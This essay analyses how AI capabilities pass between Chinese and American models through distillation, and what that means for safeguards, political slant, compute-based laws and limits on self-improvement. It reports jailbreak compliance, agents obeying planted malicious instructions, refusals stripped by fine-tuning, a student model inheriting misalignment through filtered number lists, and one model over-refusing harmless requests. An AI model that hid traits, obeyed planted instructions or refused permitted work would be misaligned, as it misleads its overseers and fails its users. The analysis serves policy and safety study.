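Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the Kimi data in Inkling's "final training phase". That is correct if the phase means everything after pre-training, but the data was used at the start of it. According to Raschka, a researcher who writes about model design, Inkling was first fine-tuned on the teachers' data and then trained with reinforcement learning, which took most of the post-training compute. Thinking Machines says the fine-tuning took only a small fraction of that compute.

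The announcement gives more than 30 million attempts for the reinforcement learning, and a rough calculation shows how lopsided the split may have been. Suppose each attempt came to 25,000 tokens, the average that Artificial Analysis measured for the finished model on its own tests. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, on top of the six for training on it. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters per token, so

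$$8 \times (41\times10^{9}) \times (30\times10^{6}) \times 25{,}000 \approx 2.5\times10^{23}\ \text{operations}.$$

Fine-tuning on a million examples of 5,000 tokens each would take about $1.2\times10^{21}$ operations, roughly 200 times fewer. Both figures are small compared with the $1.1\times10^{25}$ operations that the same rule of thumb gives for pre-training.

Compute is a poor measure of influence, though, because a few examples can have a large effect. Test scores are a better guide. Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reports that Inkling's reward on a held-out set of reasoning tests rose from 0.264 after the fine-tuning to 0.356 at release. Inkling had therefore reached about three quarters of its final score before reinforcement learning began. But Thinking Machines has not published the score before fine-tuning, so nobody outside the company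 can separate Kimi's contribution from pre-training's. A run that started reinforcement learning without the teachers' text would show how much that text mattered.

Inkling is also better than Kimi K2.5 at several things, as the two Inkling model cards show.

| Test (% correct) | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | 87.9 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 76.8 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
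| Terminal-Bench 2.1, work in a command line | 51.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified, facts | 36.9 | 43.9 | 20.6 |

The testing set-ups differed somewhat, so differences of a point or two mean nothing. A 12-point lead on Terminal-Bench is harder to dismiss, and imitation of Kimi alone is unlikely to have produced it. Kimi's text probably gave Inkling a usable starting point, with much of the further improvement coming from reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to work this way in general.

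Inkling-Small adds another distillation step. gmagazine reports that Thinking Machines trained an earlier version of it partly by on-policy distillation from Inkling, then by two weeks of reinforcement learning on programming. Inkling-Small matches or beats Inkling on the programming tests but has far less factual knowledge, the same pattern as in the published distillation experiments.

Other developers can then distill Inkling into smaller models, even if they have never heard of Moonshot. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) suggests doing this with GOLD, a method that matches the two models' probabilities even when they split text into tokens differently.

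It is unclear whether Thinking Machines has stopped using outside teachers. It announced Inkling 2 Small in November 2026 and credited the improvement to more efficient pre-training and "a large, unified RL run", according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The reinforcement learning covered hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. The company statements quoted by The Tribune don't mention where the first fine-tuning data came from. Even if the company now uses its own models to write that data, the new model could inherit some of what the original Inkling learned from Kimi, without any Chinese model appearing in its records.

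The scores also do not show whether Thinking Machines dropped the outside teachers, because a large improvement is possible with or without them. Razzaq's *Thinking Machines Releases Inkling 2 Small, a 594B MoE With 17B Active* reports that the new model scores 31 on Artificial Analysis's index, far above Inkling-Small's 13. Inkling-Small's score of 40 in July came from an earlier version of the index, so it is not comparable with the new model's 31.

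### Running, fine-tuning and learning from a foreign model

The simplest way to re-import a capability is to run the foreign model unmodified, which preserves its skills and its faults. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, serves Kimi K2.5 from its own machines, so customers can use the model without sending their data to Moonshot.

A company can also fine-tune the foreign model and release the result under its own name. Cursor, an American maker of programming software, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor acknowledged this after a developer found signs of it. A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

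In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoids. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, built a set of some 40,000 prompts around them, and trained R1 to answer factually. Perplexity reported that the model's reasoning scores hardly changed.

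Inkling was trained on a foreign model's outputs, which leaves much less evidence than fine-tuning a foreign model does. An outsider can tell that one model was fine-tuned from another by comparing their published weights, but models that share only some training text have unrelated weights. A rule against Chinese weights in government systems could therefore catch an openly published derivative of Kimi but would miss Inkling.

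Nobody can count American use precisely, because companies that download weights and run them privately do not report it to anyone. The best-known figures are from 2025. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, studied about 100 trillion tokens of its traffic with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The share going to Chinese open models rose from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year. Those figures cover customers worldwide. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz estimated that 20% to 30% of the American start-ups he saw used open models and that about 80% of those used Chinese ones, which implies that 16% to 24% of all the start-ups he saw used Chinese open models. That is one investor's impression, but it suggests that re-import was already common before Inkling.

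### Whether safeguards survive

Wei and Shu (2026) share OpenAI's concern that a copied model can lose the original's safeguards. In *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, they propose building models whose skill depends on internal constraints, so that a student model could not learn the skill without the constraints. They have not yet built such a model or run any experiments.

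In September 2025, CAISI, the US government institute that later helped test Kimi K3, found very weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreaking technique, the May 2025 version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Agents built on R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with.

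These results show the risks an American company takes on when it runs the model unchanged. They do not show that distillation removed the safeguards, because CAISI had no version of R1 from before any distillation to compare it with. DeepSeek may simply have spent less effort on refusals than American developers do.

Inkling suggests that a developer who cares about safeguards can put them back. FORTRESS tests models on harmful requests about weapons and violence and on harmless requests that look similar. A high adversarial score means the model refuses the harmful requests, and a high benign score means it answers the harmless ones.

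| Model | FORTRESS adversarial (%) | FORTRESS benign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 98.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.2 | 98.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6 | 96.9 |
| Inkling | 78.0 | 95.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0 | 55.1 |

Inkling refuses many more harmful requests than its teacher Kimi K2.5 and performs only slightly worse on harmless ones. A model's country of origin does not reliably predict how it handles harmful requests, since the Chinese GLM-5.2 scores higher on the adversarial part than Google's Gemini. Fable 5 has a near-perfect adversarial score but fails almost half of the harmless requests. Thinking Machines published these figures about its own product and admits that Inkling sometimes complies when a user disguises a harmful request as role-play.

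Restoring a model's refusals protects only the people who use the model as released. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, whether the model is Chinese or American. Retraining the model to refuse therefore does little to contain a dangerous skill that has returned through a distillation chain.

### Whether political slant survives

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort certain political topics. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from state-affiliated media. The models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested.

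The slant is uneven. *Do language models favor their home countries?* audited four models' attitudes to world leaders and found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English. An American developer who collects English answers about programming from a Kimi model is therefore unlikely to collect much propaganda.

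CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, tested whether the slant passes through outputs on an unrelated subject. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* describes how the company trained OpenAI's open-weight models on DeepSeek's answers to financial problems. The smaller student's accuracy on a finance test rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, and CTGT found no transfer of censorship. One reader objected that the result was self-evident, because such a narrow subject gives the teacher little chance to express political views. The objection is fair, but many companies would distil this way. The result is weak evidence about a general chat model that learns from millions of varied conversations.

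Further training can also remove much of the slant. Alibaba's Qwen3 usually gives false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally gives a true one, so the facts seem to be in the model and its later training suppresses them. That would explain why Perplexity could change R1's answers with a modest dataset. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to answer directly on censored subjects, and says the model strongly resisted censorship in a test by Cognition, an American company that makes AI programming tools. Cognition concludes from its own work that careful post-training can substantially reduce these risks in open models.

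In Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, CTGT's founder says US officials worry less about refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square than about wide use of Chinese models gradually moving American society towards Beijing's worldview. Such a slant would be harder to find and remove, because developers can list banned topics more easily than every subtle choice of emphasis.

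Avoiding Chinese models would not remove all of this influence. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers publishing in Nature searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for Chinese state media and identified more than three million Chinese-language documents there. American developers who train on the public web can absorb the same material without using any Chinese model. The evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

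### Traits hidden in unrelated text

*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), shows that developers who train a model on a teacher's text to copy its skills can't always filter out the teacher's unwanted traits. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

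The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for the control models.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains much of this. A simplified version starts with a teacher and student that have the same weights, and moves the teacher a small distance $\delta$ in some direction, such as towards liking owls. On an input $x$, the teacher's output then changes by about $J(x)\delta$, where $J(x)$ records how the output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights move by

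$$\Delta = \eta \sum_x J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\sum_x \lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's new position, whatever the inputs are about. This holds even when the inputs are numbers with no reference to owls, because the same weights affect both. If the two models start from different weights, the student's $J$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

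The experiments also showed that traits passed between models with the same base, but generally not between models with different bases. The companies pre-trained Claude, Kimi and Inkling separately, so the hidden effect is unlikely to have carried anything from Claude to Kimi or from Kimi to Inkling. It is a greater concern for developers who start from a popular open base, such as Qwen, and fine-tune it on text from another company's version of the same base. Any student model can learn traits that the text openly expresses, even if its base differs from the teacher's.

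### Laws that count computing power

California, New York and the European Union impose duties on developers of the most powerful models, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. They identify these models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. Distillation weakens that test because a student model can gain capabilities from its teacher without repeating the teacher's training.

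California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model must count the computing used in its original training as well as in the fine-tuning. The law has no such rule for generated text, so a developer who trains a model on a teacher model's answers counts none of the computing used to produce the teacher.

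The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A recital to the act includes synthetic data generation in the total, and the European Commission did the same in its July 2025 guidelines. This most naturally means that a developer must count the computing used by the teacher model to write the examples, but not the computing used to train the teacher.

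A hypothetical example shows how large the difference is. Suppose the teacher took $2\times10^{26}$ operations to train and uses 200 billion parameters per token. The student resembles Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters per token and which Moonshot pre-trained on about 30 trillion tokens, counting those used for its predecessor, K2. The student then learns from 4 billion tokens of the teacher's answers, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1.

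| What the student's developer might count | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | $5.8\times10^{24}$ |
| The teacher writing the answers | $1.6\times10^{21}$ |
| Fine-tuning the student on them | $7.7\times10^{20}$ |
| Total | $5.8\times10^{24}$ |
| *Training the teacher (not counted)* | $2\times10^{26}$ |

The teacher exceeds both thresholds and the student exceeds neither. Counting the synthetic data raises the student's total by 0.04%. To reach the EU threshold that way, the developer would need about 7 trillion tokens of the teacher's text, which would cost over \$100 million at \$15 per million tokens. The rule works better for a developer that generates most of its pre-training data with its own large model.

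Inkling's training compute is about $1.1\times10^{25}$ operations, slightly above the EU threshold and far below California's. It exceeds the EU threshold because of its long pre-training, not because of Kimi. The European Commission can also designate a student model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users. The EU also treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor would easily meet that test if its own training took three times as much compute as the base model's.

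New York's legislature addressed distillation in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a compute cost above \$100 million. It also covered any model produced by "knowledge distillation" from such a model if the student's compute cost exceeded \$5 million. If each GPU costs \$2 per hour and performs $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, the student in the table would cost about \$8 million to train, so it would fall under the clause.

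The clause still left several gaps. A developer who fine-tuned a downloaded base model on the same answers would spend only about \$1,000 on compute. The definition of distillation covered supervised learning, so it would probably have missed a developer who used the teacher only to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. It also required the teacher to be a frontier model by the compute test. By this estimate Kimi K2.5 is not one, so the clause would not have covered Inkling as a student's student even if Anthropic's allegation is true. The act's duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than \$100 million in total on training frontier models.

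New York has since amended the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow California's law more closely. Its heaviest duties now fall on frontier developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California. For distilled models, this threshold matters more than how a law defines distillation, because a small company could copy much of the skill of the world's strongest model and still fall below it.

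A law that tested what a model can do would avoid most of these problems. A student model that can write working browser exploits is equally dangerous however much compute was used to train it. But capability tests are expensive and their results can be disputed, while a developer knows its compute total before it has a model to test. Legislators could keep compute as a first filter and add testing for any model whose scores come close to those of a covered one. That would catch a strong student without requiring proof of which model it was distilled from.

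### What re-import offers

American companies use Chinese open models mainly because they are good and cheap. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* puts Inkling's price at \$4.68 per million output tokens, slightly more than Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 that do as well or better on text and code. But a model with a lower price per token can cost more to use if it needs more tokens. Inkling used an average of 25,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis's index and GLM-5.2 used 43,000, so GLM-5.2's output tokens would have to cost 42% less for the two models' output to cost the same per task. Similarly, CAISI found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost less than DeepSeek V3.1 for comparable performance.

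Open weights also let researchers read full reasoning traces, examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system, none of which a commercial interface allows. Researchers studying how to make a model reveal what it is hiding can use Qwen3's political falsehoods as a realistic case instead of training a dishonest model themselves. If governments blocked Chinese weights, outside researchers would lose some of the strongest models they can study this way.

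Downloaded weights also protect a user against losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to smaller countries as one of several hedges, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They warn that this hedge is more exposed to politics than people usually assume. Open weights would have helped American customers too when Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, since a company running Kimi K2.5 on its own machines would not have been affected.

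Re-import can even reduce dependence on Chinese models. On its release, Thinking Machines' Inkling became the highest-scoring American open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index, with 41 points to 38 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. American developers who had used Kimi for its open weights then had a domestic alternative, which Kimi had helped to train. A ban on learning from Chinese models would have made Inkling slower or more expensive to build, while Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models would still have been available to everyone outside the United States.

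## Whether limits on self-improvement would be undone

Chip rules, licence orders and account bans all deal with capabilities that already exist. A limit on self-improvement would apply to models that nobody has built yet, which cannot be distilled. If American laboratories stopped improving their models, Chinese developers could use distillation to catch up but would need their own research to go further. Whether foreign developers would undo a national limit therefore depends mostly on how fast they can advance without a better American model to distil, and there is little evidence on that.

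### What a limit could forbid

A government could forbid companies from using their best AI systems to design and train the next ones. It could cap an input, for example by banning training runs above a certain size. Or it could leave development unrestricted and delay the release of new models.

These rules would affect distillers in very different ways. A ban on self-improvement would leave existing models on sale, so anyone could keep collecting their answers. A cap on training runs would rarely apply to distillation, even in a country that adopted the cap, because fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers takes so little computing. A delay in release would deprive distillers of new text, but the company could continue self-improvement internally.

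The mildest proposal is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want to prepare mechanisms and are not asking anyone to slow down now. Their request does not mention distillation.

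Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democracies, then coordination with governments such as China's. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express by the public policy professional Aditya Sinha, the essay also calls for a US crackdown on distillation, chip controls and tighter security. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In his plan, action against distillation makes a slowdown possible by protecting that lead.

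Amodei (2026) proposed an actual limit on self-improvement in his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", meaning self-improvement with no human involvement. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

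The rule, as Amodei words it, covers the use of a new model to build other models but doesn't mention selling it to customers. If a company sold access to the model during the waiting period, a foreign developer could start training on its output before the company was allowed to use it to build other models. Delaying release by the same period would remove that head start, but customers would have to wait longer.

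The most restrictive proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. The abstract does not mention distillation. Distillation would matter less under such a treaty than under a national limit, because no member would be building stronger models to copy and China, the main follower, would be under the same rules. Countries outside the coalition could still use distillation to reach the permitted level cheaply.

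### Four meanings of "undone"

People who say that distillation would undo a national limit on self-improvement may mean that existing capabilities would leak abroad, that a foreign developer would start improving its own models automatically, that the resulting improvements would reach the country that set the limit, or that the limit would lose political support. These outcomes have different causes, and only some of them would defeat the limit's purpose.

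Existing capabilities would leak with or without a limit on self-improvement. If American models stopped improving, several Chinese developers might reach their level, which is a serious problem if those models can already write working exploits. But this would not raise the highest level of capability in the world, which the limit is meant to hold down. Developers who depend on American models for their progress would soon have nothing new to learn from them, and mtslive's *America First* argues that such followers would not necessarily take the lead.

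A limit would fail outright if a foreign developer copied enough research skill to run its own self-improvement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that distillation is most worrying here, because AI research is mostly software work and Chinese developers seem to have copied programming skill most. It cites a campaign attributed to Alibaba in September that targeted software engineering and long tasks. The campaign involved 151 million exchanges, more than five times the number Anthropic reported in June.

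Whether distillation would undo a limit on self-improvement depends a great deal on when the limit starts. A student model cannot learn a skill from its teacher's text if the teacher never had that skill, though it can go beyond its teacher through its own reinforcement learning. Distillers therefore cannot copy the ability to do research unaided if the limit starts before any model on sale has it, but if the limit starts later, they may already have saved the answers they need.

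Re-importing models would add nothing until a foreign developer had passed the frozen American level, because American companies would already have the same capabilities. After that, the effect would depend largely on how the limit was worded. A rule that covered only how companies use their own models would let an American laboratory do its research with a stronger foreign one. Existing laws based on computing power already have similar gaps for distilled models.

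Political support could collapse before any of this happened. President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States must keep its lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Qian, a researcher at GovAI, repeatedly heard in Washington that the country should get further ahead before considering pacing, but nobody she asked could say how far ahead would be enough. She argues that the obstacle is partly psychological, because people treat Chinese ambitions and isolated successes as evidence that China is about to win, even though Chinese models consistently trail on benchmarks.

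### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put it at "several months or more" in his testimony to the House select committee on China. Because most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, these estimates are also a fair guide to how far open models lag.

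The true lag is probably longer, because Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often use their strongest models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this. The lag may also be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months as chip controls and action against distillation take effect.

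The best public comparison for hacking is the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which completed an average of 17 of 32 steps. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the remaining gap on such tasks as real but narrowing. They cite a March 2026 report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company. If the two simulations were about equally hard, K3 in July was roughly where the leading models had been in early 2026, a lag of around five months. But K3 failed to complete a single browser exploit, which suggests a longer lag for the most dangerous skills.

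None of these figures shows how the lag would change if the leader slowed down. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this objection and divides Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The derived part comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage and the use of American models as assistants. Only the derived part would dry up if American progress stopped, and some of it would take a while.

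According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reasons that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of being a follower is somewhat larger, because followers can also buy last year's training data cheaply and skip methods that failed for others.

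The 6.5-month figure warrants caution because IFP based it partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. In those experiments, small models gained a lot from R1's text, but the large V3-Base did equally well in mathematics through its own reinforcement learning. Chinese developers' best models are more like V3-Base than the small models. But the experiments are weak evidence about long programming tasks, where a teacher model may help a strong student more.

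### A leader and a follower

A simple model shows which of these quantities matters most. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let $G$ be the gap between leader and follower in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leader gains $g$ points a year. The follower gains $a$ points a year from its own work, plus $b$ for every point of the gap, since a larger gap leaves it more to copy:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = g - (a + bG).$$

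SCSP put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, so let the gap start at 5 points. Let the leader gain 14 points a year, roughly the recent pace on Epoch AI's index. If the gap has been steady, the follower must also be gaining 14 a year, which gives

$$b = \frac{14-a}{5}.$$

A follower that does nearly everything itself ($a=12$, $b=0.4$) therefore stays exactly as far behind as one that copies nearly everything ($a=2$, $b=2.4$), which is why the size of the lag has never settled the argument about distillation.

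The two followers behave differently once the leader stops. Setting $g=0$ and solving for the time at which the gap closes gives

$$t = \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{14}{a}\ \text{years},$$

or $5/a$ years if the leader also manages to cut off all copying. The table adds a milder case in which the leader halves its pace to 7 points a year.

| Follower's own progress (points a year) | Leader stops, copying continues | Leader stops, copying ends | Leader halves its pace, copying continues |
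|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | level in 4.6 months | level in 5 months | level in 10.1 months |
| 7 | level in 5.9 months | level in 8.6 months | gap shrinks towards zero |
| 2 | level in 9.7 months | level in 30 months | gap settles at 2.1 points |

Whether a follower overtakes a limit depends on its own progress. Ending distillation delays a follower by less than two weeks if it gains 12 points a year by itself, but by 20 months if it gains only 2. Closing access is therefore most useful against the followers that depend on it most, and does very little to slow one that could manage alone.

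Catching up is also less alarming if the follower depends on copying the leader. Once it has caught up, it has nothing left to copy and advances only at $a$. A year later, it would be 12 points ahead in the first row of the table, about ten months of the leader's former progress, but only 2 points ahead in the last row. The slower pace in the last row would give the country with the limit much more time to notice and respond.

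Slowing down is safer for the leader than stopping. If the leader moves at a constant pace $g$, the gap tends towards $(g-a)/b$, which is positive as long as $g$ exceeds $a$, the pace of the follower's own work. The leader could therefore slow down considerably and stay ahead if $a$ is small, but it could hardly slow down at all if $a$ is 12.

Political support for a limit might also fail in the months when the evidence is least informative. In the model, three months after the leader stopped, with copying still possible, the gap would have fallen from 5 points to 1.7, 2.0 or 2.4 for $a=12$, 7 or 2. A test like the Epoch index could not reliably distinguish these results. Critics would see China closing the gap alarmingly fast and could easily conclude that it was about to take the lead, even if it was copying nearly everything and about to slow down sharply.

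A delay in release works differently because the leader keeps advancing. If the leader holds each model back for $\delta$ years, the follower can copy only older models, and the true gap eventually grows from 5 to $5+14\delta$ points. A six-month delay adds 7 points, or six months of progress, while the gap between the models on sale eventually returns to its original size. ChinaTalk reaches much the same conclusion without using equations. In the mathematical model, though, most of this widening takes months if the follower depends on copying and several years if it does not.

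### Where the model could fail

The 5-point starting gap comes from one pair of models and equals only about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch's average gap of seven months would be about 8.2 points. Starting from that gap would lengthen all the times for a complete stop in proportion, so the follower would catch up in 7.5, 9.7 or 15.9 months if copying continued, and in 8.2, 14 or 49 months if it ended. The assumption that the gap is steady is also doubtful, since SCSP's own estimates fell sharply and then rose again within a little over two years.

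The follower's own progress is unlikely to stay constant. It would rise if the follower began to automate its research, which is the outcome that people setting a limit should worry about most. A follower that reached the frozen level with $a=2$ might rise above 2 if models at that level could do most of the work of building better ones. The follower's progress could also fall, because some of the progress counted as its own relies on American papers, researchers trained at American companies and American chips.

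Chips may be the most important of these. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, originally expected in November, could slip into 2027 under the new rule on overseas data centres. It also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who predicted that the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's rate of progress would fall by about half. Some developers are working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips instead, and Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expects it to become clear in 2027 whether this approach can sustain long training runs.

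Copying may also not work the way the model assumes. IFP's estimate suggests that distillation instead recovers about half of whatever lead the American laboratories would otherwise have. A Chinese developer's homegrown level would then be 13 months behind, and distillation would lift its models to 6.5 months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower kept its current pace, the follower's homegrown level would catch up after 13 months, and the boost from distillation would have shrunk to nothing by then. Distillation would narrow the gap in the meantime but would not change when the follower overtook the leader.

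No leader could cut off copying completely, either. ChinaTalk points out that hiding a model's reasoning leaves its code and actions visible, because customers need them. It also cites research in which student models improved a lot after training on reasoning that another model had reconstructed from a question, an answer and a short summary. Imperfect access controls would still help a good deal against the follower with $a=2$. It would draw level in about 14 months if they removed half of its copying, 23 if they removed 90%, and 30 if they removed all of it.

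The largest weakness is perhaps the index itself. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which is a problem for any rule that depends on the size of a lead. A single score also does not show whether a model is good at AI research, so two developers could have the same score when only one could build a better successor.

### Whether open models can do research

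Thinking Machines reports that it had its Inkling 2 Small model fine-tune a Qwen model. AI researchers do this kind of work, but it is routine, has many public examples, and is easy to check with a test score. Self-improvement also requires a system to decide which experiments are worth running, interpret ambiguous results, and find methods that make the next model stronger than itself. The company's account of its own product is weak evidence that the model can do these things.

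Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its successor without human involvement, but might be able to in the near future. He also thinks that AI's growing ability to help build new models has been the main cause of faster progress since the summer of 2026. Partial automation therefore already matters, and a foreign developer with an open model good enough to write and debug training code could benefit long before the model could replace the developer's researchers.

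Automated research also needs computing power. An automated researcher has to test its ideas by training models, and a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's chips can run far fewer tests of the same size. Copied research skill would probably speed up such a developer less than it speeds up the company it came from. The leader loses that advantage if it is under a limit and leaves its own automated researchers idle.

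### Who expects a national limit to hold

David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, argues that it would be self-defeating for the United States to slow down alone. 80,000 Hours quotes him saying that the country is only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts". This is a strong argument against a long pause. If a dangerous system takes two years to make safe and China is nine months behind, a two-year American pause may change who builds the system without preventing it. Chinese developers have also shown ability of their own. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) cites DeepSeek and Moonshot as examples and concludes that the strategy of restricting China "has shown its limits".

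But Sacks's figure describes the lag while Chinese developers have new American models to follow. How quickly they catch up with those models is a poor guide to how quickly they would move beyond them. His argument needs the follower's own progress to be fast, as in the first row of the table, and he would have to show that separately.

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down if they also restrict access to chips and models. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic claims closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its statement on open-weight models, the company says distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make it equal or superior. If that is right, a follower would need its own chips to seriously undermine a limit on self-improvement.

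The leader-and-follower model supports combining the two kinds of control. Suppose the leader has stopped and the follower gains 7 points a year from its own work. With distillation, the follower catches up in 5.9 months. Ending distillation alone would lengthen that to 8.6 months, while chip controls that cut the follower's own progress to 2 points a year, with distillation unchanged, would lengthen it to about 13 months. Doing both would lengthen it to 30 months. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) similarly argued that the United States probably cannot stop distillation entirely and should make it harder for China to do the parts of training that distillation cannot replace. Chan told VOA that action against distillation is likely to affect some Chinese developers sooner, through updates to existing models, while limits on remote computing would mainly affect the large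 training runs behind new flagship models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, since the policy would protect its products. In his New Indian Express column, Sinha sees another difficulty in Amodei asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. He cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In the case closest to Amodei's plan, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. The model's remedy is to make the laggard more afraid of a catastrophe, which restricting its supply of chips does not do. Chip controls can still slow the laggard, but they may make it harder to persuade China that both countries face the same danger.

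ChinaTalk is more optimistic about the United States acting alone. It argues that an American limit would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have fewer advances to follow, so the United States could regulate without an agreement and probably keep its lead. It also notes that each step in capability takes several times more computing than the last, so giving up a large share of computing slows progress less than one might expect. By IFP's figures, 16 times the computing is worth 13 months. If every doubling is worth the same, American laboratories could give up half their computing and lose only about 3 months of their lead.

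Zvi agrees, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The evidence supports a modest slowdown better than a long stop. A slower leader still produces new models that set the direction for others, and it can speed up again if a follower gets too close. If the leader stopped completely, a Chinese developer that kept its current pace would catch up in only about 13 to 14 months, even if China started as far behind as ChinaTalk estimates it would be without following the leader.

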